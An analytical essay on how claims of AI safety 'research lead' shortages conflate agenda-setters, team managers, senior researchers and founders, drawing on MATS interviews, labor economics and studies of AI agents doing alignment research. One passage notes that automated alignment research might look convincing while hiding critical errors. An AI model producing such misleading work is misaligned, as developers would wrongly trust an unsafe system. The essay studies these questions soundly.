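# The ambiguity of "research lead" in claims about AI safety talent shortages

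## What "research lead" means in AI safety hiring, and what a shortage claim asserts

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and much of it is technical research on the systems themselves. *AI safety technical research*, a career review from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that around 300 people were working in 2022 on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. This young field has grown quickly since then, and the people who fund it, hire for it and study it often complain that it is short of research leads.

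That sentence could mean that too few people can decide which research questions are worth pursuing, that too few can supervise and develop other researchers, that the field lacks experienced researchers who do good work with little supervision, or that too few people start organizations. Funders who read it differently could respond differently. A funder worried about research direction might pay for long stretches of independent study. One worried about supervision would do better to recruit experienced managers from other industries, and one worried about missing organizations would offer seed money.

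Actual shortage claims tend not to separate these readings. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, a commenter described a key bottleneck as finding "people who can identify research directions (and then lead relevant projects)". These are different skills, and a field could have many people with each but few with both. The commenter also wanted directions that might actually reduce the risk, but didn't say who would judge this. Without defining the role further, the commenter used this bottleneck to question why career guides send people into software engineering at all, given how many talented engineers there are.

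### Four roles

Job titles are a poor guide to who does what, so defining the roles by the work is safer. The last column of the table below is often the most useful, because losing people with the same title can create very different gaps.

| Role | A typical week | Answerable for | What stops if they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setter | Reading, arguing and writing about which questions matter; proposing projects and killing others | Whether the direction was worth the effort | The flow of new projects, though current ones may run on for months |
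| Team manager | One-to-one meetings, hiring interviews, comments on plans and drafts, decisions about who does what | Whether the people on the team do good work and get better at it | Hiring and supervision; junior staff lose the person who catches their mistakes |
| Senior individual contributor | Designing and running experiments, writing code or proofs, reporting results | Their own results | The projects in their hands |
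| Founder | Raising money, recruiting, dealing with funders, lawyers and the board | The organization's money, staff and survival | In the early years, possibly the organization |

A combined role is a post or category that calls for one person to fill two or more of these roles, as many posts do. University professors, for example, set a research agenda, supervise the graduate students who pursue it, and teach.

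The roles also don't always go together. A team manager can run a group whose direction somebody else chose, and an agenda-setter can work alone and influence other people's research through writing. People also move between roles, sometimes unexpectedly. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the researcher Neel Nanda, recounts that Nanda joined Google DeepMind expecting to be an individual contributor. When the leader of the company's mechanistic interpretability team (which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks) stepped down, Nanda took over with no management experience. The field did not need an outside recruit to fill that post, but it may have lost a senior individual contributor, depending on how much research Nanda kept doing personally. A head count of "research leads" would not show whether it did.

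### How one phrase came to cover several jobs

The term "research lead" can be traced through career advice. Rohin Shah's *FAQ* (2021), which advises people who want to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), separated those who lead research from those who help carry it out. Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) adopted this scheme almost word for word, crediting Shah. In that version, research leads add value mainly "by choosing and leading good research projects", and research contributors mainly "by executing projects quickly".

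Neither writer thought the line was sharp. Leads still need some skill at execution, and contributors still have to choose how to move a project forward. According to the guide, an empirical lead needs strong research taste, meaning skill at judging which questions and experiments are worth the effort, and an empirical contributor needs moderate taste. Employers' job titles did not cleanly separate leads from contributors either. At DeepMind, both Research Scientists and Research Engineers could lead a project if they won over their manager and collaborators, though only the scientists were expected to. Anthropic called everyone a Member of Technical Staff.

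The guide draws the line there because people in lead roles mostly had PhDs. DeepMind required a doctorate for its Research Scientists but not for its Research Engineers, and elsewhere the people who ended up choosing and leading projects usually had one anyway. There were exceptions, and the guide includes an April 2022 count of ten people without PhDs who were doing a lead's work and seemed clearly worth funding. The two-way split works reasonably well for helping newcomers decide whether to spend five or six years on a doctorate, but it was not designed for counting how many people of each kind the field lacks.

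Rogers-Smith's "lead" category is poorly suited to counting because it groups together people with different roles. It includes people who propose and run individual projects, a description that fits many senior individual contributors. It also includes professors, although they mentor students as well. A much smaller group within the category can set good and novel research agendas. Rogers-Smith treated this group as facing a high bar and gave Paul Christiano and Chris Olah as examples. Both are agenda-setters by any definition, but they are also founders, Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Olah, with others, of Anthropic. The guide hardly mentions founding, except to say that a PhD should ideally equip someone to pursue their own agenda at an existing or new organization.

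80,000 Hours later adopted this division on a page that lists Shah among the reviewers and thanks Rogers-Smith. It broadened the definition of a research lead to someone "proposing projects, managing a team and setting direction". The earlier guide's general definition did not include managing a team, and only professors had to look after other people's development.

In the same career review, 80,000 Hours makes a separate claim that jobs in the field are hard to get because of a shortage of managers. If research leads manage teams, this could be the same as the research-lead shortage. It could equally be a shortage of people who can supervise, whether or not they set the research direction. The review does not specify which. It does include the claim that the vast majority of research leads have PhDs, which is easy to believe of people who choose research questions but is of little use to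 someone who wants to manage a team.

### What MATS asked employers

MATS asked employers the question more directly in two interview studies, to learn whom it should train. MATS is a training program that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for a few months of AI safety research.

MATS ran the first study in the winter and spring of 2024. Its staff held 31 interviews, each lasting between half an hour and two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. The interviewees spoke on condition of anonymity, and MATS published a summary of their consensus instead of individual answers. MATS began the project to check the common claim that a lack of research leadership is the main constraint on AI safety, and judged it partly right. The study focused on technical work because MATS did not think it had enough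 material on governance organizations to include them.

MATS Research conducted 23 more interviews in the fourth quarter of 2025, this time covering some policy and governance roles. One person, John Teichman, conducted, analyzed and wrote up all the interviews. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organizations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funders and government bodies. It described the result as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", and warned that the governance interviews were few. Its summary of the interviewees lists hiring managers, funders and "research leads", without indicating which role the research leads had.

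These studies are good evidence of how employers in the field think about hiring, but weak evidence of how many positions they need to fill. The 2024 results are rankings, such as one type of researcher placing above another at growing organizations, so they don't show whether an employer has two vacancies or twenty. Anonymity presumably made respondents more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing an employer's answer with its actual hiring.

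The choice of interviewees also matters. For the case studies of four American occupations in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (2013), Barnow, Trutko and Piatak interviewed employers, unions and worker associations, because employers sometimes report a shortage where workers see an employer unwilling to use the existing workforce efficiently. They still regarded interviews as an imprecise way to detect a shortage. MATS's lists of interviewees have no category for applicants whom employers turned down. Existing organizations also have their own perspective. One reader of the 2024 study likened asking them how many original thinkers they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

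MATS sorted researchers into three types: Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers. Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link experimental work to theory and use their own models of the problem to choose between research agendas. The 2025 study describes them more boldly, as people who create entirely new research paradigms. Iterators are strong experimenters who work in tight loops of trial and feedback, usually within an existing agenda. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work as communicators and as managers of projects and people.

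"Connector", "Iterator" and "Amplifier" correspond only loosely to agenda-setter, senior individual contributor and team manager. "Connector" describes a way of thinking, which a beginner can have, and MATS reported many aspiring Connectors among its applicants in 2024. An agenda-setter gives other people a direction to work in, which most beginners with big ideas do not do yet. "Iterator" covers everyone from a newcomer running someone else's experiments to a veteran who needs no instructions, and only the veteran is a senior individual contributor. "Amplifier" includes team managers and much of the staff of organizations that recruit and train people for the field, many of whom supervise no research.

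The two schemes can group the same people differently. Rogers-Smith used Chris Olah and Christiano as the two models of a research lead who sets agendas, but in 2024 MATS listed Christiano as a Connector and Olah as an Iterator. MATS also listed Nanda, who by Wiblin's account runs a team, as an Iterator. These classifications are compatible, because MATS was describing how people work and Rogers-Smith what they had achieved. So "employers want Iterators" does not imply "employers do not want agenda-setters", since Olah was classed as both. MATS cautioned that abilities converge with experience and that experienced researchers are often hard to classify neatly. Research leads are experienced on every reading of the phrase, so the types are least dependable for the people the shortage claim is about.

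The MATS typology has no founder type. MATS observed in 2024 that most small labs grow around a single Connector's vision and that new organizations need Amplifiers, but its staff said in discussion that they had deliberately avoided saying much about what founding an organization requires. The absence of founders from the MATS results is therefore not evidence about founders.

### Three senses of "shortage"

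A shortage claim is a claim that there are too few people for some role. Even when the role is clear, the meaning of "too few" often goes unstated. American labor economists ran into this problem in the 1950s and 1960s, when complaints about a shortage of engineers and scientists were widespread. Hugh Folk (1968), in *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, listed eight popular uses of the phrase and noted that scientists, who are precise about their own jargon, used it as if everyone knew what it meant. Three senses cover most shortage claims about AI safety.

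The plainest sense is the vacancy sense, in which posts stay empty at the pay on offer. Barnow and colleagues define an occupational shortage as a sustained state in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing wage and conditions in a particular place and time. If D(w) is the number of people employers want at pay w, and S(w) is the number who would take the work, the shortage is D(w) − S(w). Raising w shrinks the shortage because more people come forward and employers want fewer of them. A nonprofit with a salary ceiling may search for a year for a team manager whom an AI company could hire in a month. There is then a shortage at the nonprofit's pay, but perhaps not at the company's. Folk had little sympathy for employers in that position, and wrote that engineers were "simply not worth their cost" to employers whose ceilings lay below the market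 rate.

A shortage can last for years even if pay is rising. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, proposed the idea of a dynamic shortage, in which demand keeps rising while employers are slow to notice the shortage and raise their offers. A companion paper by Kenneth Arrow (1958), *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, gives the mathematics. In a one-market version, suppose growing demand adds e unfilled posts a year, while rising pay removes a fraction r of the gap each year. The gap X then changes at the rate e − rX and settles at e/r. If demand adds ten posts a year and half the gap closes each year, twenty posts stay unfilled indefinitely, even though pay keeps rising and everyone is responding sensibly.

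Arrow's full model has many linked markets, in which one kind of worker can partly substitute for another. When demand rises steadily in some of them, pay usually ends up rising in all of them, including those where demand has not shifted. If AI companies bid up pay for experienced experimenters, the pay of team managers may rise too. Rising pay for "research leads" as a group would therefore not show which role started the rise, which makes it harder to infer a shortage from salaries.

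Still, pay is better evidence of a shortage than complaints are. In *Supply and Demand for Mathematicians and Physicists*, David Blank and Stigler (1957) argued that without data on relative salaries, complaints of shortages are "highly subjective, and possibly quite imaginary". They preferred to define a shortage as supply growing more slowly than demand at recent salaries, so that salaries rise. According to Folk, they found no shortage of engineers by that test up to at least 1955. Arrow and Capron replied that the complaints had begun only after the Korean War, so the earlier data was irrelevant. Folk, with more years of data, found that salaries did indicate a shortage from 1953 into the 1960s. Economists with good data and explicit definitions could therefore still disagree about which years to examine, and most claims of a shortage in AI safety come with neither data nor definitions.

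In the ability sense, a shortage means that too few people can do the work at any realistic pay. Folk called a version of this the "limited pool of ability". S(w) barely rises however high w goes, at least for some years, so a generous offer mostly moves a capable person from one employer to another. This may well be what people mean when they say that good agenda-setters are rare. It is also the hardest sense to check, because the answer depends on who counts as able, and employers usually decide that through a hiring bar, the minimum standard they set for a post.

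Carolyn Veneri's *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?* (1999) describes how employers can report a shortage even when they have filled the job with a qualified person. When workers are plentiful, employers get used to a certain caliber of candidate, and when the market tightens they may have to settle for someone short of their ideal. Licenses set at least a minimum standard for nurses and teachers, but there is no license for research taste. An employer who says that nobody suitable applied could be describing a real limit on human ability or a standard that rose because many people applied last year, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

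People in AI safety often use "shortage" in another sense, to mean that one more person in the role would do a great deal of good. In this marginal-value sense, the value of an additional person must far exceed the cost of employing them, but there need not be a vacancy. A philanthropist might think one more founder is worth millions of dollars even though no employer has a post for a founder. The closest concept in the older literature is the social definition of a shortage, which Blank and Stigler described and set aside. Under that definition, there is a shortage of doctors or teachers if there are fewer than are needed to meet some social goal.

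*Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* (William Butz, Bloom and colleagues, 2003) explained why the difference has practical consequences. It separated five ways in which the supply of scientists might be "low", including falling short of what the nation is thought to need and of market demand. Only unmet market demand corrects itself, because it raises pay and higher pay attracts people. A national need can persist indefinitely if nobody funds salaries, grants or posts to meet it. Much AI safety work is in this position, because the people it would protect do not pay the researchers' wages, and the need creates a vacancy only when someone funds the post.

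A role can be in shortage in the marginal-value sense but not in the vacancy sense. In the 2025 interviews, MATS Research heard a strong current preference for Iterators to work on established agendas, but added that producing agenda-setters might have the higher expected value for the field. On that evidence, a funder could be right that AI safety is short of agenda-setters while a hiring manager is also right that it has no openings for them.

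## Agenda-setters: people who decide what to research

Much of an agenda-setter's work happens before anyone runs an experiment, and it is easiest to follow in a real case.

### From a threat to an experiment

Setting a research agenda starts with a view of what could go wrong. One current agenda, automating alignment research, is based on the expectation that AI agents will outperform people at many intellectual tasks and that AI companies may eventually let these agents do alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, pursued this agenda in the hope of speeding up progress on alignment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explained that automated research might look convincing while containing critical errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice, which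 would leave developers confident in an unsafe system. Someone who expected human researchers to keep up with AI progress would have much less reason to take that risk.

A view like this suggests far more projects than anyone could run, so the agenda-setter has to find a question that researchers can answer soon. Chen and colleagues asked whether AI agents could retrain a model to stop a known bad behavior while largely preserving its abilities. They could have started with how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, or how to learn what a model knows but does not report, but progress on these problems is hard to measure. Deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) already had public benchmarks, and slow human work was holding back progress on them. Mistakes would also be less dangerous, because fixes would be judged by tests chosen in advance.

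For its first experiments, the team chose ten failures and small open models, and limited each training run to about half an hour on one AI chip so the agents could try hundreds of ideas. It also tried a harder case, in which the model Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

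Agenda-setters also have to drop lines of work that fail. Here one failure was clear because training against a single benchmark produced fixes that did not carry over to other tests. Most such decisions are harder, because a broad research direction can disappoint for years without producing a decisive negative result. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Braun, a researcher, thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that had not worked out, and complained that job and funding incentives discouraged such research. A user called Buck replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because the people working on it could have done something else, but was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its own ambitious program.

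### What employers and funders wanted

Few organizations in MATS's 2024 interviews wanted more Connectors, the conceptual thinkers in its typology, though most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of influential ideas. MATS listed the most wanted types for AI companies, small technical organizations, growing ones and independent research. Connectors appeared only on the list for independent research, below Iterators. Academics valued Connectors more than AI companies or small labs did, but they too mainly wanted Iterators.

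Most small labs were already pursuing one Connector's vision and had little use for a second. Safety teams at AI companies had a large backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators to clear it. Even a famous Connector could be a poor fit for an employer whose leaders didn't believe in that person's ideas.

Funders of independent researchers told MATS they had plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals within a few promising existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. MATS inferred that these funders would also prefer applicants who approached research as Iterators. That is plausible, but the funders' preference was about proposals, and someone who can set an agenda can still propose a project within an existing one.

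One of the study's contributors later recalled that many interviewees had said things like they wanted fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. This recollection is too rough for precise estimates, but it shows how Connectors can rank low and still be in demand. If twenty organizations gave that answer, they would want between twenty and forty Connectors in total.

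In late 2025, employers still preferred Iterators for immediate hiring, but a majority of the technical organizations that MATS Research interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine work of running experiments. MATS added that AI companies were looking for people closer to a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with extreme research taste.

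That forecast runs until late 2027, so nobody can yet check it. The 2024 interviewees had not agreed about future needs, and MATS had not formally assessed how well its earlier findings held up. Employers may be right that Connectors will become more valuable and still not create any posts for them.

The 2025 interviews also showed that organizations wanted experienced researchers who could set research agendas and work independently because they had too few senior people to supervise juniors. An employer that is happy with its current agenda might require this ability only to reduce the need for supervision. Its vacancy would look like demand for an agenda-setter, even if the new hire spent years working on somebody else's agenda.

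### Do research agendas work like chief executives?

The reader who compared MATS's question to asking a company how many chief executives it wants identified a real problem, because an organization may rightly want one agenda while the field needs several. Suppose ten labs each pursue one agenda, and four serious risks fall outside all ten. Every lab could truthfully report that it needs no more agenda-setters, even though the field could use four more. None of the labs has much reason to hire someone who would divert it from its own agenda.

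An agenda-setter who publishes a good argument for a new direction might influence a dozen labs, but only one of them pays the salary. Each lab therefore has less reason to fund this work than the field as a whole does.

The comparison fits small labs better than AI companies. A large company can have several safety teams, each with its own direction, so it has room for more than one agenda-setter. The backlog of experiments better explains why these companies preferred Iterators.

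It doesn't explain the funders' answers either. Investors can back new companies, and with them new chief executives, whether or not existing companies want the competition. Grantmakers can similarly fund new research agendas, and they can see what the whole field is missing better than a single lab can. Yet the funders in 2024 also wanted more work on existing directions. They may have judged that those directions still offered the best returns, or they may have seen many new agendas and thought most were weak, but the interviews don't show which.

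Readers of the 2024 study argued about the first possibility. One said that returns fall as more people join the same direction, because a hundred people already working on interpretability, for example, may have made most of the easy discoveries. The MATS contributor replied that each existing agenda could probably absorb more than a hundred extra Iterators, given enough managers and, to a lesser extent, money. But the contributor meant the advice to favor Iterators and Amplifiers over Connectors to hold for "at least a few months", and did not claim it would hold indefinitely. Since AI agents can now run many experiments, a backlog of experiments is a weaker reason to hire Iterators than it was in 2024.

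### Too few ideas or too few good ones

MATS saw many applicants who aspired to be Connectors, the people who originate research directions, but little interest in them from employers. It therefore suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced ones, and worried that they might not be equipped to refine their ideas or to lead. When MATS asked one interviewee whether another person with big ideas would help, the interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because many people with big ideas did not have very good ones.

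The field can be short of capable agenda-setters even when it has a surplus of aspiring ones. If a hundred people propose new agendas and three proposals are worth funding, a funder will feel overwhelmed by applicants even if the field could use ten good agendas. Encouraging another hundred beginners to apply might yield three more good proposals, but it would also double the work of finding the good ones.

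Most interviewees thought the reliable way to identify a strong Connector was for several experts to talk with the person at length, usually over weeks, though a few believed general intelligence or programming tests would be enough. Training Connectors is also slow, because they develop partly by arguing with experienced researchers, who have little time to spare. MATS decided to favor Iterators in its program, partly because it expected that with enough experience they would often do well in roles suited to Connectors. If MATS is right, a head count of Connectors would miss some future agenda-setters who are now running other people's experiments.

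All of this assumes that experts can recognize a good idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) needed to check that assumption to test whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in response to 45 research questions. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to a coin toss. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement was 68% among the judgments they held with strong confidence.

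Baig and colleagues also analyzed transcripts of the discussions. They attributed 23% of the disagreements to different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% to different views about how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. In another 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. When a funder complains that good ideas are scarce, it may be partly because the funder and the applicants expect different things to work.

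The 53% figure probably understates how well experts can judge an agenda. The researchers had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussion. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post doubted that such a setup gave humans or models enough resources to form a considered opinion. The proposals had also passed several rounds of filtering, so the researchers may have seen few that were obviously bad. Weeks of conversation with a candidate should reveal much more, although nobody has measured how often experts agree after that.

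### Whether AI changes the scarcity

If AI models could judge research directions well, experts would need less time to find the good ones. TASTE directly tests part of this skill. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident in their choice after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed 60% of the time. No other model did clearly better than guessing, and the lowest score was about 41%.

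General ability evidently does not guarantee that a model will agree with safety researchers. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, both among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the models are hard to rank. Some of their errors may also be fixable. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favor the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this.

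A perfect score would not show that a model could set an agenda. Opus 4.6 based its proposals on pitches for four-month fellowship projects, which are much smaller than an agenda, and the models being tested had to choose between finished proposals rather than come up with their own. A low score doesn't prove bad judgment either, because the test treats experienced researchers' preferences as the right answer, and a model would lose marks for recognizing a neglected direction before they did.

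Chen and colleagues tested AI's ability to come up with research ideas and got much better results. For each of their ten alignment failures, five automated researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier work, proposed training methods, tested them and shared their results. On each benchmark, the agents' score was the fraction of the possible improvement that they achieved:

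(score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. With two benchmarks, a method that achieved 40% of the possible improvement on one and 10% on the other would score 20%, and a method that achieved no improvement on one of them would score zero. This rewarded the agents for finding methods that worked across several tests. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

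For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged, because the human researchers could not improve their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 attempts.

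A second comparison is more relevant to agenda-setters. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents did not need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start.

But "direction" here meant a training method for a problem that humans had already chosen, with benchmarks and rules that humans had also set. The agents had no chance to decide that sycophancy mattered less than some failure nobody had measured. Chen and colleagues noted that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark. The agents also tended to follow the existing literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique.

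That makes them sound more like Iterators than Connectors, but their lack of originality may partly reflect what Chen and colleagues asked for. When the team accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning methods scored 64 for novelty on sycophancy and 66 on power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. The novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks, but in open-ended audits the power-seeking method did much better and the sycophancy method did worse.

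Research on other subjects gives mixed evidence about which research tasks are difficult for AI. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat an expert baseline at designing experiments for a fixed research problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

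*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests otherwise. It had six models read the research literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared the proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models took up the communities' tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on to use.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a model could predict where a research community will go just by following trends, without being able to find a better question than an expert did. An agenda-setter is most useful for finding an important direction that others have missed. *IdeaTaste* offers little evidence that models can do this yet, because expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

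For now, AI is better at pursuing a research direction than at choosing one for the field. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), the forum user frmsaul proposed giving AI the problems that have easily checked numerical scores. This could free human researchers to build threat models and decide which scores are worth improving.

Cheaper experiments would make a good agenda more valuable, but they would not necessarily increase the number of agenda-setters the field needs. Suppose an agenda employs fifty Iterators, ten Amplifiers and one Connector, roughly the proportions that interviewees mentioned in 2024. A budget of 610 salaries would support ten agendas. If AI reduced each team to eleven people, including one Connector, the same budget would support 55 agendas, ignoring the cost of computing. The field could then use 55 agenda-setters if it had that many agendas worth pursuing.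 If it had only ten, it would need no more agenda-setters than before, and perhaps fewer if one person could direct several of the smaller teams.

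## Team managers: people who supervise researchers

Employers who want dozens of Iterators also need people to manage them. But "manager" covers at least three jobs in AI safety, and a person can be good at one and poor at another.

### Three jobs with one name

Line management is much the same in any workplace. It includes hiring, giving feedback, deciding on pay and promotion, and dealing with conflict. Technical supervision means looking closely at someone's research, for example to catch a flawed comparison before an experiment uses up a month of computing. A fellowship mentor guides a newcomer's project for a few months, and then the newcomer moves on.

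Line management depends least on research taste. In spring 2024, Anthropic advertised for a *Team Manager, Interpretability* to look after careers, performance and recruiting, and to help a Technical Research Lead carry out the research agenda. The manager would not be primarily responsible for the research direction. Anthropic asked for at least two years of management experience but treated a year of technical experience as a bonus.

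Being good with people doesn't help much with the technical side of supervision. Suppose a junior researcher's new training method fails to make a model more honest. The supervisor has to work out whether the idea is wrong, the code has a bug or the test doesn't measure honesty, and then decide whether the problem deserves another month.

Some fellowships divide mentoring between two people. At MATS, according to *What I like about MATS and research management*, a mentor by default meets each participant for 30 minutes a week and discusses only the research, while a research manager provides one-to-one support. *About my job research manager* lists tasks ranging from career coaching, mock interviews and logistics to reviewing papers and suggesting experiments, so parts of the job require technical judgment. MATS staff have compared themselves to role-playing game characters who each have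 15 skill points to spread across the role. Anthropic's fellowship has a similar arrangement, in which the program's lead manages some fellows directly and coordinates with mentors on technical guidance.

A research manager at MATS has a different job from a Research Manager at Anthropic, who hires staff and manages their performance. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* warns readers to check what the work involves before committing, because the title means different things in different places.

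Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that mentorship was the main bottleneck in the field. In the same interview, he called Amplifiers the dominant hiring need at organizations with 10 to 30 staff. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* also reports Kidd's view that the field is bottlenecked on research managers. All three claims may be right, but Kidd told Haimes that an Amplifier is a bit different from a research lead or mentor, so a shortage of one is only weak evidence of a shortage of the others.

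### How a lack of supervisors limits hiring

In late 2025, MATS Research heard that each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality falls. An organization with money and good applicants for ten junior posts might still leave most of them empty because nobody has time to check the work. More money or more junior applicants would not change this. The organization then raises its hiring bar and looks for people who need little supervision.

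A contributor to MATS's 2024 study estimated, in a reply to a reader, that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators. The same person recalled interviewees asking for 50 Iterators and 10 Amplifiers, which is five Iterators per manager, the bottom of that range.

An organization with m managers who can each supervise k people can take on at most m × k Iterators, up to the 50 it wants. The table below gives the results if it finds only four of the ten managers, assuming it has money and suitable applicants for every research post.

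| Iterators per manager | Managers needed for 50 Iterators | Iterators hired with 4 managers | Research posts left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 7 | 8 | 28 | 22 |
| 10 | 5 | 40 | 10 |

If each manager supervises five Iterators, an organization missing six managers can't employ 30 researchers it could otherwise pay for. If each supervises ten, the organization is only one manager short, even though it asked for ten. The range of five to ten is one person's estimate, and the right number presumably depends on how experienced the researchers are.

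The number of people one manager can supervise also depends on the job. *Research Manager, AI Governance* advertises a part-time post at a fellowship, guiding 8 to 14 fellows. A MATS mentor who met each of ten participants for half an hour a week would spend only five hours a week in those meetings. Neither figure shows how many permanent employees one person can supervise well.

The empty research posts may never appear on a job board, because an employer has little reason to advertise them when it has no one to supervise the new hires. Someone counting advertisements could find six openings for managers and none for Iterators, and conclude that the organization had all the researchers it wanted.

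The MATS contributor estimated that a manager is responsible for about half of a team's output, and so is worth 2.5 to 5 employees. This estimate holds only if the organization could not have hired the team without the manager and can find people for it once the manager arrives. In the first row of the table, a fifth manager would allow five more hires, but an eleventh would allow none because the organization wants only 50 Iterators.

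Employers can also promote their own researchers, and the contributor noted that many do. But if an organization with four managers and 20 Iterators promotes six Iterators, it has its ten managers and only 14 Iterators, so it needs 36 newcomers to reach 50. It has also taken six people who know its work away from their experiments.

The problem could grow as more juniors enter the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. If they all took junior research jobs, they would need between 200 and 500 managers at the MATS contributor's ratio. Probably most won't, since some will return to their studies or other careers and some can already work alone. If a fifth did, they would still need 40 to 100 managers, in a field that had around 300 technical researchers in 2022.

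However, a lack of supervisors doesn't explain every unfilled team. MATS Research also found larger, well-established organizations that clearly had the capacity to grow but were held back by internal headcount limits, which another manager would not remove.

Mentors may also be less scarce than they appear. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that people seeking mentorship tend to contact the most prominent researchers, who have the least time. He thought junior people, such as someone who had joined his team in the last six months, could often mentor a newcomer quite well. His point applies less to line managers, because few employers would give that role to someone six months into the job.

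### Which employers want managers

In the 2024 interviews, technical organizations with fewer than ten staff had little need for Amplifiers, because money was generally tight and the founders could usually manage people themselves. As organizations approached about 20 staff, they developed a strong need for help managing people and projects. MATS ranked Amplifiers above Iterators at organizations with 10 to 30 staff, and below them on the safety teams of AI companies.

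These growing organizations did not require an Iterator's speed or a Connector's vision, although either could be useful. MATS concluded that the common claim that research leadership was lacking applied mostly to mid-sized organizations that needed more leadership capacity, and that people skills often mattered more there than high-level insight. This suggests that when people said the field was short of research leads, at least some of them needed team managers.

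By late 2025, MATS Research was hearing that demand for Amplifiers was growing. But its examples included people who run projects across several organizations or turn technical work into policy, so demand for team managers could be growing more slowly.

In 2024, MATS thought that plenty of people in the general workforce had an Amplifier's skills, and that organizations often succeeded in hiring them even when they had little background in AI safety. But it also thought that too few people were arriving from other fields and too few technical staff were moving into management. The problem therefore seems to be less a lack of ability than a failure to recruit or train people who could do the work. Kidd told Haimes that the field had no good training process for Amplifiers and that relatively few MATS alumni had taken such roles, so the fellowships are adding many more researchers who need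 managers than people who want to manage them.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also describes research managers as particularly hard to find. Its author had been around the field for only four months and warned that most of the review relied heavily on MATS and Kidd. MATS knows this market well, since it employs research managers and trains junior researchers who need supervision, but repeated reports from MATS should not count as independent confirmation.

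Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, gave a different answer in December 2025 when Wiblin asked which roles were hardest to fill. Shah wanted people who would build obvious safety measures into the company's Gemini models without breaking anything else, which meant more software engineering and less machine learning research. He didn't mention managers, though that doesn't prove his team had enough of them.

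Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 people by April 2024, ten of them hired during 2023, and its *Circuits Updates* (2024) announced plans for substantial further growth. The team expected management capacity to limit that growth and called managers the most important role it was hiring for. A commenter on the 2024 MATS study raised this as an objection to the study's finding that AI companies mostly wanted Iterators.

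The MATS contributor saw no contradiction, because a team needs far fewer managers than Iterators. At 5 to 10 people per manager, a team of 17 needs two to four managers. A single manager vacancy could hold up a lot of hiring and deserve to be the team's top priority, even if the team had many more openings for researchers.

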